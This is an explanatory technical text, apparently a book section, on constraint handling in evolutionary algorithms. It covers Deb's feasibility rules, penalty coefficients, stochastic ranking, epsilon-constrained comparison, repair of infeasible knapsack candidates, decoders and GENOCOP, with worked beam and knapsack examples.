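Here f_max is the objective value of the worst feasible candidate in the current population, or zero if there is none. Adding it places every infeasible candidate behind every feasible one. The formula needs a selection method that uses only the order of the scores. Under proportional selection, the size of v relative to f would matter, and the user would need a weight again.

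Suppose the population consists of beams A and B from the earlier sections, a heavy but safe beam C, and a very light beam D that exceeds its stress limit by 30 per cent. The worst feasible beam weighs 130 kilograms, so f_max is 130.

| Beam | Weight (kg) | Violation | Fitness under the rules | Penalised score, R = 110 | Penalised score, R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.1 | 130.1 | 91 | 180 |
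| B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 130 | 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| D | 60 | 0.3 | 130.3 | 93 | 360 |

In Deb's version of the tournament, each candidate competes twice. If the first round pairs beam A with C and B with D, the winners are C and B. If the second pairs A with D and B with C, the winners are A and B. The new population has two copies of B, one of C and one of A. Beam A survives only because D, its opponent in the second round, is also infeasible.

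The rules rank the four beams in the order B, C, A, D, and so does a linear penalty with any R above 500. In any population where no two violations are equal, a large enough R reproduces the rules' ranking. The rules therefore save the user from choosing R, but they treat infeasible candidates as harshly as a very large R would.

### What the user still has to choose

With five constraints, a general penalty function has five weights. The rules remove the need to convert violation into units of the objective, but the constraints still have to be weighted relative to one another, and users normally set these relative weights by normalising.

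The way violations are added up can also change which candidate wins. Suppose one beam exceeds both its stress limit and its deflection limit by 30 per cent, while another exceeds only its stress limit, by 50 per cent. The second beam wins on the linear sum (0.5 against 0.6), but the first wins on the sum of squares (0.18 against 0.25). Deb used the linear sum and said that squaring would make no difference to his method, but that is true only with a single constraint. In their 2011 survey, Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello give a version of the rules that uses squared inequality violations.

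These choices affect only comparisons between infeasible candidates, so they matter most when the feasible region is hard to find. Until the search finds a feasible candidate, it minimises v, and it can get stuck if v has a local minimum outside the feasible region. Deb acknowledged that violation may not rise steadily with distance from the boundary. He expected this to do little harm once the population contained a feasible candidate, and left the question for later study.

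### An earlier version with a weight

The first rule is older than Deb's paper. Powell and Skolnick used it in 1993, and Michalewicz traces it to the 1989 guidelines of Richardson and colleagues. Powell and Skolnick scored infeasible candidates by f(x) + R v(x), then raised all those scores by the same amount so that none was better than the worst feasible candidate.

Their method differs from Deb's in how it ranks infeasible candidates. At R = 50, beam A scores 85 and beam D scores 75, so D ranks ahead even though its violation is three times A's. Until the search finds a feasible candidate, the method works as an ordinary static penalty, and a low R can keep the population at a false optimum outside the feasible region.

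Deb compared the two methods on a two-variable problem whose feasible region is a thin crescent covering about 0.7 per cent of the search space. Both used the same genetic algorithm. His rules found a feasible solution in all 50 runs and came within 1 per cent of the optimum in 29. With R = 1, Powell and Skolnick's method came that close in 17 runs and found no feasible solution in 11.

This is Deb's cleanest test of the third rule, because nothing else changed. But a weight of 1 was a poor choice for this problem, where moving from the unconstrained optimum to the constrained one raises the objective from 0 to 13.59. In Deb's tests on another problem, Powell and Skolnick's method performed about as well as his own when the weight R was large. The third rule therefore seems to help mainly when the weight is badly chosen.

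### Deb's tests

Deb tested the rules on nine problems, with 50 runs for each setting. He stored the variables as real numbers and used simulated binary crossover, which places two children symmetrically around the midpoint of their parents. The children are usually closer to their parents when the parents are close together. In most of the tests he also added mutation and niching, which keeps the population diverse.

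Several of the problems came from Michalewicz's comparison of six methods:

- On the ten-variable problem, 41 of the 50 runs came within 1 per cent of the optimum of 24.306. The median was 24.409, against 29.258 for the method that Deb cites as the best in the earlier study, with about the same number of evaluations.
- On the eight-variable problem (optimum about 7,049), the median was 7,220, better than the best result of any earlier method (7,378). The worst run still ended above 10,000.
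- On a five-variable problem with three equality constraints, 19 runs came within 1 per cent of the optimum, with a tolerance of 0.001 on each equation.

Deb's algorithm differed from Michalewicz's in its crossover, mutation and selection as well as in its treatment of constraints, so these comparisons can't show how much the rules contributed.

On a problem with five variables and 38 inequalities, all 50 of Deb's runs with niching and mutation beat the best solution in the literature, which was −1.9051. The best run reached −1.9146. In a later study, an evolution strategy obtained 1.905 (with the sign reversed) in every run on what appears to be the same problem, so the improvement may only reflect a slight difference in Deb's version of the problem.

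### The welded beam again

Deb also returned to the welded beam (best known cost about 2.38), on which his static penalties had done so badly. Deb and Agrawal, in *A Niched-Penalty Approach for Constraint Handling in Genetic Algorithms*, give the results for real-valued variables in full:

| Niching | Mutation | Generations | Runs within 1% of best known | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 500 | 0 of 50 | 3.83 |
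| Yes | No | 500 | 28 of 50 | 2.39 |
| Yes | No | 4,000 | 28 of 50 | 2.39 |
| Yes | Yes | 4,000 | 50 of 50 | 2.38 |

Every run in the last row ended within about 0.1 per cent of the best known cost. These runs had eight times as many evaluations as those in the first two rows but, judging by the third row, the extra evaluations did little without mutation. Deb's mutation starts by changing about one variable per candidate, by roughly 1 per cent of its range, and ends by making much smaller changes to all the variables. This probably helped the search refine designs that were already good.

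The first row is the most informative about the rules themselves because its runs used neither niching nor mutation. Of these 50 runs, 34 ended more than 50 per cent above the best known cost. Large static weights gave similar results, as expected if the rules rank candidates in nearly the same order.

Deb repeated the test using his rules with binary strings, the encoding used in the static-penalty runs. No run came within 50 per cent of the best known cost, with or without niching. With niching, the best design cost 3.82 and the median was 8.90. The gain in reliability over static penalties therefore depended heavily on the encoding and on niching.

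One reason for the difference is that single-point crossover can produce children far from two neighbouring parents. Suppose a variable runs from 0 to 15 and only the values from 6 to 9 are feasible. The feasible parents 7 and 8 are 0111 and 1000 in binary. Cutting after the first bit and swapping the tails gives 0000 and 1111, or 0 and 15, both well outside the feasible range. Simulated binary crossover would put the children between 7 and 8 about half the time.

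The coarse binary code is a smaller part of the explanation. Each variable had 10 bits, and near the best design one step in beam thickness changes the cost by about 3 per cent. Steps that large make it hard to get within 1 per cent, but they can't explain a median of 8.90.

Deb did not run the static penalty with real-valued variables, niching and mutation, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the rules. A large fixed weight might have done nearly as well in the same algorithm, but the user would have had to know that it was large enough.

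### Keeping the population varied

The rules remove infeasible candidates quickly. In a tournament between two candidates, an infeasible one can win only if the other is also infeasible, so if half of the population is infeasible, only about a quarter of the winners are. Another round, with no new variation, would leave about 6 per cent. In Deb's crescent problem, the feasible share rose from about 0.7 per cent to more than 90 per cent in about 25 generations. A single early feasible candidate can therefore take over the population, as it can under a large static weight.

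Niching slows the takeover by limiting which feasible candidates compete. Deb's procedure is:

1. Pick a feasible candidate and draw a feasible opponent.
2. Measure the distance between them, with each variable scaled to its range.
3. If the distance is below 0.1, compare their objectives as usual. Otherwise, draw another opponent.
4. If a quarter of the population's worth of opponents have all been too far away, the first candidate wins without a comparison.

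In a crescent-shaped region, for example, the best solution may lie in the lower arm while the best candidates so far are in the upper one. Ordinary selection would soon eliminate the candidates in the lower arm. With niching, they compete mainly with each other, and some survive to produce better ones. The method adds two settings, the distance and the number of opponents, but neither has units, and Deb used the same values throughout.

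Niching preserves variety only among feasible candidates. When the optimum lies on the boundary of the feasible region, infeasible candidates close to it are useful too, but the rules still eliminate them. In *A Study of Mechanisms to Handle Constraints in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello describe three attempts to address this in an evolution strategy. The first used the rules alone, and it converged too early on some problems and had trouble reaching the feasible region on others. The second let a candidate with a good objective value survive whether or not it was feasible. This improved the results, but on one problem the search found no feasible solution. They concluded that infeasible candidates are worth keeping only if they lie near the boundary.

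Their third version kept 100 survivors from 100 parents and 300 offspring. Each survivor's place had a 3 per cent chance of going to the best infeasible candidate, chosen for its low violation and good objective. On average, about three places per generation went to such candidates, enough for them to recombine with several feasible ones.

On 13 benchmark problems, with 30 runs each, this version found the optimum of seven and came close on the rest. It used 240,000 evaluations per run, compared with 350,000 for stochastic ranking. On the eight-variable problem, its mean result was 7,253, compared with 7,559 for stochastic ranking. It did worse on the problem with three equality constraints, with a mean of 0.166 compared with 0.057, where the optimum is 0.054. The third version also changed the type of evolution strategy, the recombination and the initial step sizes, so these results can't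 be attributed to the 3 per cent rule alone.

Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello then looked for problems their algorithm could not solve. On five of 11 new problems, every result they report, from best to worst, was infeasible. Those five had at least four equality constraints each, while the other six had at most three. Large numbers of inequality constraints did not seem to matter, since the algorithm had no trouble with the problem that had 38.

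### From genetic algorithms to other methods

The rules spread quickly because they fit any algorithm that compares candidates in pairs. In differential evolution, each new candidate competes with one existing candidate for its place, so the rules can replace the usual comparison of objectives. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for problems with several objectives, needed one change: a feasible candidate beats another feasible candidate only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

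Lampinen applied the same idea to the constraints in differential evolution. Under his third rule, an infeasible candidate must be at least as good as its infeasible rival on every constraint to win, so the algorithm doesn't need to add violations or put them on a common scale. However, many comparisons have no winner. According to the survey by Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, an algorithm based on this rule had difficulty with more than three constraints.

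The survey called the feasibility rules the most popular constraint-handling technique of 2011 and named premature convergence as their main drawback. To counter this in differential evolution, some researchers produced several new candidates per parent, and Brest periodically replaced the worst candidates with random ones. Particle swarms often needed an added mutation operator. In one study the survey describes, a static penalty gave slightly better results than the rules in the same algorithm, but only with weights chosen separately for each problem.

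The rules are still used, sometimes in altered form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* includes two versions among the methods its controller can select during a run. One follows Deb. The other also puts feasible candidates first but ranks infeasible ones by objective value, which would place beam D ahead of beam A.

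Deb thought his approach unsuitable for classical methods that move a single point at a time. His fitness formula needs a population, but two candidates can be compared without one. *DE-2LS* (2026) uses a similar comparison in a local search that tries to improve the best candidate late in a run. The comparison stops the search from accepting a design with an excellent objective but a large violation, and lets it reduce the violation if the current best is still infeasible.

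Researchers also use the rules to rank whole algorithms. *ZIVARI-TLBO* (2026) applied them to results on engineering problems, and differential evolution came first with an average rank of 4.93, ahead of the paper's own method at 5.20. That method found feasible designs for the welded beam in 29 of 30 runs but none for the speed reducer or three-bar truss, so its results on those two problems could be ranked only by how much they violated the constraints.

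*Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) restricts the feasibility-first ordering to hard limits. The method ranks feasible designs first, orders infeasible ones by their scaled violations, and requires the final recommendation to be feasible. If the gain in overall preference justifies it, the method may relax limits that the parties to a design are willing to negotiate.

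## When should a candidate that breaks constraints win?

An infeasible candidate never beats a feasible one under Deb's rules, but it sometimes does under a penalty function, depending on the penalty weight R. Runarsson and Yao worked out exactly when this happens and concluded that an algorithm could control these wins directly, without R.

### Where two candidates change places

Suppose two candidates have objectives f₁ and f₂ and violations v₁ and v₂. Their penalised scores are equal when

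f₁ + R v₁ = f₂ + R v₂

Solving for R gives the critical penalty coefficient of the pair:

(f₂ − f₁) / (v₁ − v₂)

Two candidates swap ranks when the penalty weight R passes their coefficient. Beam A from the earlier sections weighs 80 kilograms and has a violation of 0.1, and beam D weighs 60 kilograms and has a violation of 0.3. Their coefficient is (60 − 80)/(0.1 − 0.3) = 100, so beam D ranks ahead when R is below 100 and beam A ranks ahead when R is above 100. If one candidate has both a better objective and a smaller violation, the coefficient is negative and no penalty weight can reverse the order. Two feasible candidates have no coefficient because their violations are both zero.

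Adding the safe beams B (100 kilograms) and C (130 kilograms) gives four more critical values: 133 for B and D, 200 for A and B, 233 for C and D, and 500 for A and C. The four beams can therefore appear in only six orders:

| R | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 100 | D, A, B, C |
| 100 to 133 | A, D, B, C |
| 133 to 200 | A, B, D, C |
| 200 to 233 | B, A, D, C |
| 233 to 500 | B, A, C, D |
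| above 500 | B, C, A, D |

Weights of 250 and 450 produce the same ranking, so they have the same effect on the next generation under tournament or ranking selection. But raising the weight from 190 to 210 moves a safe beam into first place.

Runarsson and Yao find the two ends of this range by comparing neighbours. When the beams are ordered by objective alone (D, A, B, C), the smallest coefficient between neighbours is 100. Any weight R below 100 leaves this order unchanged, which they call underpenalisation. When the beams are ordered by violation, with the objective breaking the tie between B and C, the largest coefficient between neighbours is 500. Any R above 500 is overpenalisation, because the objective no longer affects how an infeasible candidate ranks. The objective and the violation both influence the ranking only if R lies between 100 and 500.

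The limits move as the population changes. If a safe beam of 105 kilograms replaces beam C, the upper limit drops from 500 to 250, and a penalty weight of 300 that had balanced the two quantities now overpenalises. This helps explain why a weight that suits one stage of a run may not suit the next. Runarsson and Yao point out that an algorithm could choose what share of neighbouring pairs should be decided by violation, then calculate the matching R from the critical coefficients in each generation. Their simpler method sets the share directly.

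### Stochastic ranking

Their method, stochastic ranking, sorts the population with a randomised version of bubble sort, a simple procedure that repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order:

1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Go down the list and compare each candidate with the next one. If both are feasible, compare their objectives. If at least one is infeasible, compare objectives with probability P and violations otherwise. Swap the two if the lower one wins.
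3. Repeat the sweep as many times as there are candidates, but stop early if a sweep makes no swaps.

Setting P = 1 underpenalises, while P = 0 overpenalises and gives the same order as Deb's rules with squared violations. For values of P in between, an infeasible candidate can rank above a feasible one, but only if its objective is better. At P = 0.45, beam A beats beam B in 45 per cent of their comparisons. A large violation is a disadvantage only against other infeasible candidates, so beam D, which is much further from safe, has the same 45 per cent chance against B.

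P must be below one half for the ranking to favour feasible candidates. Even a small bias adds up over many sweeps, as Runarsson and Yao show with the binomial distribution. If an infeasible candidate has a better objective but a larger violation than all its rivals, its chance of winning more than half of 200 comparisons is about 47 per cent at P = 0.5, 22 per cent at 0.475, 7 per cent at 0.45 and 0.2 per cent at 0.4.

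The number of comparisons also matters. At P = 0.45, the same candidate would win more than half of 20 comparisons about 25 per cent of the time. Adding sweeps therefore has much the same effect as lowering P, and Runarsson and Yao recommend tying the number of sweeps to the number of candidates and adjusting only P. They ranked 200 candidates in their own tests, so a user who copies P = 0.45 into an algorithm with a population of 20 gets a noticeably more lenient ranking than theirs.

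### How often should the objective decide?

Runarsson and Yao tested several values of P with the same evolution strategy and 13 benchmark problems as in their comparison with penalty schedules. They did 30 runs per problem, each with up to 350,000 evaluations, except on g12, where each run had 35,000.

Values of P slightly below one half gave the best results. At P = 0.45, all 30 runs found the optimum on six of the problems. The best earlier results came from a method that maps the feasible region onto a cube and used 1.4 million evaluations. Stochastic ranking did better on every problem except g02, where its best solution was better but its average was worse.

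With strict feasibility-first ranking (P = 0), the results were worse on six problems and roughly the same on the other seven. This is a fairer test of that ranking than most, because only P changed between the two sets of runs. The six problems include all four with equality constraints, and g12, whose feasible region consists of separate spheres. Infeasible candidates should be most useful on problems like these, where the feasible region is thin or broken into pieces.

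Raising P to 0.475 improved the results on most problems, especially g13, which has five variables and three equality constraints. But on g10, the eight-variable problem from the earlier sections, only 6 of the 30 runs found a feasible solution. As P approaches one half, feasible solutions become very hard to find on almost every problem. The exception is again g12, because its unconstrained optimum is feasible.

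The best value of P also varied from problem to problem. On g06, 20 of the 30 runs found the optimum at P = 0.45, and all 30 did at P = 0.425. P = 0.45 is a compromise that worked reasonably well across this set, and a user with a new problem might do better with a slightly different value. Still, Runarsson and Yao needed only one value of P for all 13 problems, whereas a fixed penalty weight would have had to suit objective values as different as 0.05 and 30,000.

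The ranking only partly explains the good results. On g10, Runarsson and Yao also cut the rate at which the evolution strategy adapts its step sizes to a quarter, which gave significantly better results than those at both P = 0.45 and P = 0.

Later studies favoured stochastic ranking less clearly. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello describe an evolutionary programming method in which it showed no clear advantage over the feasibility rules, and a hybrid with local search in which the rules worked better. In ant colony optimisation, where simulated ants build solutions and mark the promising ones, stochastic ranking gave better and more reliable results than traditional penalties but had trouble finding feasible solutions to some problems. Another group combined it with differential evolution and got very competitive results, but they replaced the fixed value of P with a schedule that lowered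 it during the run, so that the final population contained only feasible candidates.

### A tolerance that shrinks

Stochastic ranking lets an infeasible candidate win by chance, however large its violation. The epsilon-constrained method lets it win only if its violation is small. Takahama and Sakai (2008), in *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, compare two candidates as follows:

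- If both violations are at most ε, or if they are equal, the candidate with the better objective wins.
- Otherwise, the candidate with the smaller violation wins.

(Here ε is a limit on the total violation v. In the first section, the same letter stood for the fixed tolerance on a single equality.)

These rules are the same as Deb's when ε = 0, and only the objective counts when ε is infinite. At ε = 0.2, beam A counts as feasible and beats beam B because it is lighter. Beam D loses to both because its violation of 0.3 exceeds ε. When ε drops below 0.1, beam A no longer counts as feasible, so beam B beats it.

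For any ε above zero, the best candidate under this comparison is the one with the best objective value among those with a violation of at most ε. In the (x − 2)² example, where x may not exceed 1, that is x = 1 + ε. At ε = 0.1 the optimum is 1.1, the same as for a squared penalty with R = 9. Takahama and Sakai prove that, if the objective and the violation are continuous, these optima approach the true one as ε goes to zero, much as the optima of a penalty function do when its weight goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the search finds the optimum for each value of ε, so it doesn't guarantee success in practice.

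Unlike R, ε does not depend on the scale of the objective, so it stays the same whether the user weighs the beams in kilograms or in grams.

The tolerance is most useful for equality constraints. Suppose two variables must add up to 1 and the search has found a point almost exactly on that line. Nearly every new candidate is slightly further from the line, so it loses under Deb's rules even if its objective is much better, and the search can barely move along the line. With a tolerance, the search can move within a band around the line, guided by the objective, before the band narrows.

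### Setting the schedule

Takahama and Sakai reduce the tolerance according to

ε(t) = ε(0) (1 − t/T)^c

up to generation T, and set it to zero from then on. The starting value ε(0) comes from the first generation. The algorithm sorts the random candidates by violation and normally takes the value one fifth of the way down the list, so about 20 per cent of the candidates start within the tolerance. This also fits ε to the units of the constraints.

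The exponent c controls how quickly the tolerance shrinks. With ε(0) = 0.2 and T = 1,000, the schedule gives:

| Generation | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.162 | 0.118 | 0.000005 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.006 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Beam A beats beam B until generation 292 with c = 2, until generation 129 with c = 5, and until generation 6 with c = 100.

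A tolerance that starts too high can lead the search the wrong way, just as a low early penalty can. In the whole-number example where 0 to 3 and 11 to 14 are feasible and the objective is lowest at 8, the best feasible candidate is 3. If ε starts at 4, a search from 5 goes to 8, then moves to 11 as ε shrinks and stays there. If ε starts at 2, the search stays at 5 until ε shrinks, then moves down to 3. Starting at 2 also solves the original gap example, in which the search has to cross from 3 to 7 and stop at 10. But in a real problem, the user would not know how wide the gaps are. Takahama and Sakai report that a low starting tolerance finds feasible solutions quickly but makes the search less reliable at finding the optimum, and that a high one is slower.

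Shrinking the tolerance ε too fast can also cause failures. Takahama and Sakai tried an adaptive version that moves ahead in the schedule whenever all but some of the worst candidates have violations below ε. A setting η determines how many of the worst it ignores, so a higher η shrinks ε faster. They ran it 25 times on each of four benchmark problems with equality constraints. With η = 5, every run succeeded, and the average number of evaluations on g03 fell from about 90,000 under the fixed schedule to about 46,000. With η = 6, six of the 25 runs on g03 failed, while the other three problems had no failures and took fewer evaluations than with η = 5.

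### Against stochastic ranking and in competitions

Takahama and Sakai compared their method with the published results for stochastic ranking on the same four problems. Their method used 200,000 evaluations per run, compared with 350,000 for stochastic ranking, and reached the same solution in every run. On g05, which has three equality constraints, that solution had an objective value of 5,126.497. Stochastic ranking found it in its best run, but its median was 5,127.372 and its worst result was 5,142.472.

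The comparison does not show which ranking method is better, because Takahama and Sakai used differential evolution, while Runarsson and Yao used an evolution strategy. Takahama and Sakai did not report runs with ε fixed at zero, which would have shown how much the tolerance added to Deb's rules in the same algorithm.

Their result on g03 shows that a search can use all the slack in a relaxed equality. The true maximum is 1, but every run returned 1.0005001. The equality requires the squares of the ten variables to add up to 1, and a tolerance of 0.0001 lets them add up to as much as 1.0001, which raises the maximum to the value the runs returned.

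Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello report that a version of the epsilon-constrained method with differential evolution had the best overall results in a 2006 contest on 24 constrained problems. Takahama and Sakai later found the optimum of 23 of these problems in every run, but no feasible solution to the remaining one, in a chapter of *Constraint-Handling in Evolutionary Optimization* (2009, edited by Mezura-Montes).

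Both versions also used gradient-based mutation, which estimates how each constraint changes with each variable and moves an infeasible candidate by the step that should remove its violation. If the algorithm has to estimate these changes numerically, each step takes one extra check of the constraints per variable. In the 2009 version, c was 100, T was 2,500 and each run lasted 12,500 generations. By generation 250 the tolerance was below 0.003 per cent of its starting value, so the comparison was practically the same as Deb's for almost the whole run. Much of the success in finding feasible solutions presumably came from the gradient steps. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello remark that the method still depended on these steps for its best results and that nobody seemed to have studied their contribution separately.

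By 2010 several methods could solve the 2006 problems, so *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2010 Competition* (Mallipeddi and Suganthan, 2010) set 18 new ones, each in 10-variable and 30-variable versions. *Comparison of Results on the 2010 CEC Benchmark Function Set* (Suganthan, 2010) ranks Takahama and Sakai's entry first of 12, with an average rank of 2.75. It was first or joint first on 16 of the 36 tests, but tenth on one. Mallipeddi and Suganthan's own entry came second, with an average rank of 4.11. It combined several constraint-handling methods, including stochastic ranking and the epsilon comparison. Brest and colleagues' entry, which came third, applied the epsilon comparison to 60 per cent of the population and compared the rest by objective alone.

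### What is left to tune

Stochastic ranking has one main setting, P, which has no units and can stay the same throughout the run, so the user doesn't need to know the run's length in advance. The epsilon-constrained method needs a starting level, a final generation T and an exponent c. None of these depends on the scale of the problem, but T has to fit the length of the run. Takahama and Sakai recommend setting T anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of the run and c anywhere from 2 to 100. Their 2010 entry had eight settings, counting those for differential evolution and gradient-based mutation. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello still regarded the need to tune ε carefully as the method's main shortcoming. Both methods also leave the user to decide how much each constraint counts towards the total violation.

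The epsilon comparison is easier than stochastic ranking to add to an existing algorithm, because it can replace any comparison between two candidates. Stochastic ranking needs a sorted population, which differential evolution doesn't normally have. Sorting 200 candidates takes up to 39,800 comparisons per generation, although this adds little to the run time if evaluating a candidate requires a simulation.

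Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise two classical techniques, stochastic ranking and the epsilon comparison, in *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*. Stochastic ranking wastes information because each comparison uses either the objective or the violation and ignores the other. The epsilon comparison uses both but gives priority to the violation, so the search may settle on a feasible solution that isn't the best one.

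Their alternative measures how far apart two candidates are in objective value and in constraint violation, converts each difference into a whole-number rank, and adds the two ranks. They report that algorithms using it reached the best feasible solution faster and more reliably on benchmark problems from 2006 and 2017. Because the ranks are added, a better objective value can again offset a larger violation. The intervals used to assign the ranks determine how much it can offset, so they serve partly the same purpose as R in a penalty function.

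## Can every candidate be made feasible instead?

The methods so far let candidates break constraints and then need a rule for ranking them. An algorithm can do without that rule if every candidate it scores is feasible. It can repair infeasible candidates, build each candidate from instructions that always produce a feasible result, or use operators that keep candidates inside the feasible region. None of these approaches needs a penalty weight, and repair, unlike rejection, still makes some use of an infeasible candidate.

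### Repairing an overfull knapsack

Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kilograms and wants the most valuable selection from four items:

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Tent | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Stove | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Rope | 3 | 9 | 3 |

This is a 0/1 knapsack problem, and a candidate is a string of four bits, one per item. The objective f is minus the total value, but this section gives the value itself, so higher is better. The best selection is the lamp, tent and rope, which together weigh exactly 10 kilograms and are worth 46.

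Suppose crossover produces a candidate with all four items, weighing 14 kilograms. Greedy repair keeps removing the item with the lowest value per kilogram until the rest fits. It removes the rope, which leaves 11 kilograms, and then the stove. The result is the lamp and tent, worth 37.

Random repair removes items in a random order. In this example, it reaches 46 a quarter of the time, when it removes the stove first, and averages about 37.9. It does better than greedy repair in 5 cases out of 12 and worse in 3.

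Greedy repair does badly here because it leaves 3 kilograms unused, exactly the weight of the rope it removed first. A second pass that puts back whatever fits would raise the value to 46. With hundreds of items, the unused space is a much smaller share of the capacity, and greedy repair usually gives the better result.

### Scoring only or writing back

The algorithm can put the repaired version into the population, or keep the original and use the repaired version only to score it. Researchers call the first approach Lamarckian, after the theory that organisms pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. They call the second Baldwinian, after the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps an organism survive but doesn't change its genes. With the Baldwinian approach, the user has to save the repaired version of the best candidate, because the original may be infeasible.

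Whether the algorithm writes the repair back affects what later mutations can do. Suppose greedy repair has reduced the four items to the lamp and tent, and a mutation then removes the tent. If the algorithm wrote the repair back, only the lamp is left, worth 12. If it kept the original, the stove and rope are still there, and with the lamp they fit and are worth 37.

Michalewicz quotes a finding by Whitley and colleagues that writing repaired candidates back into the population is often extremely fast, but that on some functions it ends at a local optimum, while using the repaired candidates only for scoring finds the global optimum. In 1993 Orvosh and Davis proposed a compromise, the 5 per cent rule. According to this rule, the best results for many combinatorial problems come from writing back 5 per cent of repaired candidates and using the others only for scoring.

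Michalewicz soon doubted the rule. In many of his experiments on combinatorial problems, another rate worked better or the rate made no significant difference. On ten numerical problems with nonlinear constraints, 15 per cent clearly worked best. In *Comparison between Lamarckian and Baldwinian Repair on Multiobjective 0/1 Knapsack Problems*, Ishibuchi, Kaige and Narukawa (2005) give the rate in Michalewicz's work as 20 per cent, and add that Houck and colleagues got good results with 20 and 40 per cent.

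Later tests on knapsacks also conflict. Mumford's *Comparing Representations and Recombination Operators for the Multi-Objective 0-1 Knapsack Problem* reports that Michalewicz and Arabas tried rates from 0 to 100 per cent and found no significant difference. Mumford found the same in her own experiments with two or more knapsacks, but doesn't print the results. Simões and Costa, in *An Evolutionary Approach to the Zero/One Knapsack Problem*, found 5 per cent better than 100 per cent with an operator that moves a segment of one candidate into another, but give figures only for 100 per cent.

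Ishibuchi and colleagues tested the choice on a problem with 500 items and two knapsacks. Each selected item goes into both knapsacks, with a different weight and value in each, and the aim is to find the best trade-offs between the two total values. They ran each version 30 times and measured the average distance from each optimal trade-off to the nearest solution found, so lower is better:

| Order of removal | Writing back | Scoring only |
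|---|---|---|
| Same for every candidate | 632 | 502 |
| Varied at random | 269 | 103 |

Scoring only was better than writing back with either order of removal, but the order mattered more than that choice. In a run with the fixed order, every candidate was infeasible after the third generation, and each eventually carried about 60 surplus items. The 5 per cent rule also worked well. This conflicts with Mumford's finding on similar problems, but she used a different evolutionary algorithm, so the best rate may depend on the algorithm as well as the problem.

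### Building a solution from instructions

A decoder treats a candidate as instructions for building a feasible solution. In the knapsack problem, the candidate can be an ordering of the items. A first-fit decoder takes the items in that order and packs each one that still fits. For the ordering stove, lamp, tent, rope, it packs the stove and lamp, skips the tent because the load would reach 11 kilograms, and packs the rope. That selection weighs 9 kilograms and is worth 37. The ordering rope, tent, stove, lamp gives the best selection, worth 46. A next-fit decoder stops at the first item that doesn't fit, so it would pack only the stove and lamp from the first ordering, worth 28.

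Michalewicz lists five conditions for a good decoder, which he credits to Palmer and Kershenbaum:

1. Every feasible solution has at least one code.
2. Every code produces a feasible solution.
3. All feasible solutions have the same number of codes.
4. Decoding is fast.
5. A small change in the code makes a small change in the solution. This property is called locality.

The first-fit decoder fails the first condition. Thirteen selections, including the empty knapsack, weigh 10 kilograms or less, but the decoder can produce only the three that have no room for another item. This does no harm, because adding an item would improve any of the other ten.

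It also fails the third condition. Of the 24 possible orderings, ten give the best selection, ten give the lamp, stove and rope (worth 37), and four give the tent and stove (worth 41). A random ordering is more likely to produce the worst of the three than the second best. If the best solution to a problem had very few codes, the search could easily miss it.

Michalewicz describes another decoder that goes through the items in order of value per kilogram and packs each one marked 1 in a bit string if it fits. Each of the 13 feasible selections then has a string that produces it, and three of them have two. The string 1111 produces the greedy selection, which happens to be the best one in this example.

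### Random keys and locality

Ordinary crossover can produce invalid orderings. Cutting (2, 4, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3, 4) in the middle and swapping the tails gives (2, 4, 3, 4), which repeats item 4 and omits item 1.

Bean's random keys avoid this. Each item gets a key, a number between 0 and 1, and the decoder sorts the items by their keys. The keys 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 give the order 2, 4, 1, 3. Any mixture of two lists of keys is another list of keys, so crossover always produces a valid ordering. For scheduling on several machines, the whole-number part of a key can specify the machine and the decimal part can set the job's place in the order. If jobs 1, 2 and 3 have keys 2.31, 1.80 and 2.07, job 2 runs on machine 1, and job 3 runs before job 1 on machine 2.

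Random keys have not always performed well. Coello Coello describes a DNA fragment-assembly problem on which they did worse than ordinary orderings used with operators designed for orderings. *Empirical Analysis of Locality, Heritability and Heuristic Bias in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Raidl and Gottlieb, 2004) reports that Hinterding reached a similar conclusion for the knapsack problem.

The ordinal code also works with ordinary crossover, but its locality is weak. Each number gives a position in the list of items not yet taken. To decode 3, 1, 2, 1, the decoder takes the third item from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, then the first of those left, and so on, which gives the order 3, 1, 4, 2. Changing only the first number to 1 gives 1, 2, 4, 3, so three of the four positions change. Raidl and Gottlieb note that one changed number can affect every later choice, and that in the worst case weak locality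 makes the search behave like random search.

### Operators that stay within linear constraints

GENOCOP, which Michalewicz and Janikow introduced in 1991, keeps candidates feasible when all the constraints are linear. It first uses the equations to eliminate variables. If the fractions x₁, x₂ and x₃ of three ingredients in a mixture must add up to 1, it replaces x₃ with 1 − x₁ − x₂ and searches only over x₁ and x₂, so the equation needs no tolerance. The remaining constraints are x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

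Mutation changes one variable within the range that the others allow. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, it picks a new x₁ between 0 and 0.8. Crossover takes a weighted average of two parents. Averaging (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) with equal weights gives (0.3, 0.5), which is feasible because linear constraints define a convex region.

GENOCOP needs a feasible starting point. Coello Coello explains that it searches for one by sampling, prompts the user for help if sampling fails, and then fills the first population with copies of that point.

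Its successor, GENOCOP III, handles nonlinear constraints by repair. It keeps one population of search points that satisfy the linear constraints and another of reference points that satisfy all constraints. To score an infeasible search point, it picks a reference point and tries points on the line between the two until it finds a feasible one. One version moves halfway to the reference point, then three quarters of the way, and so on.

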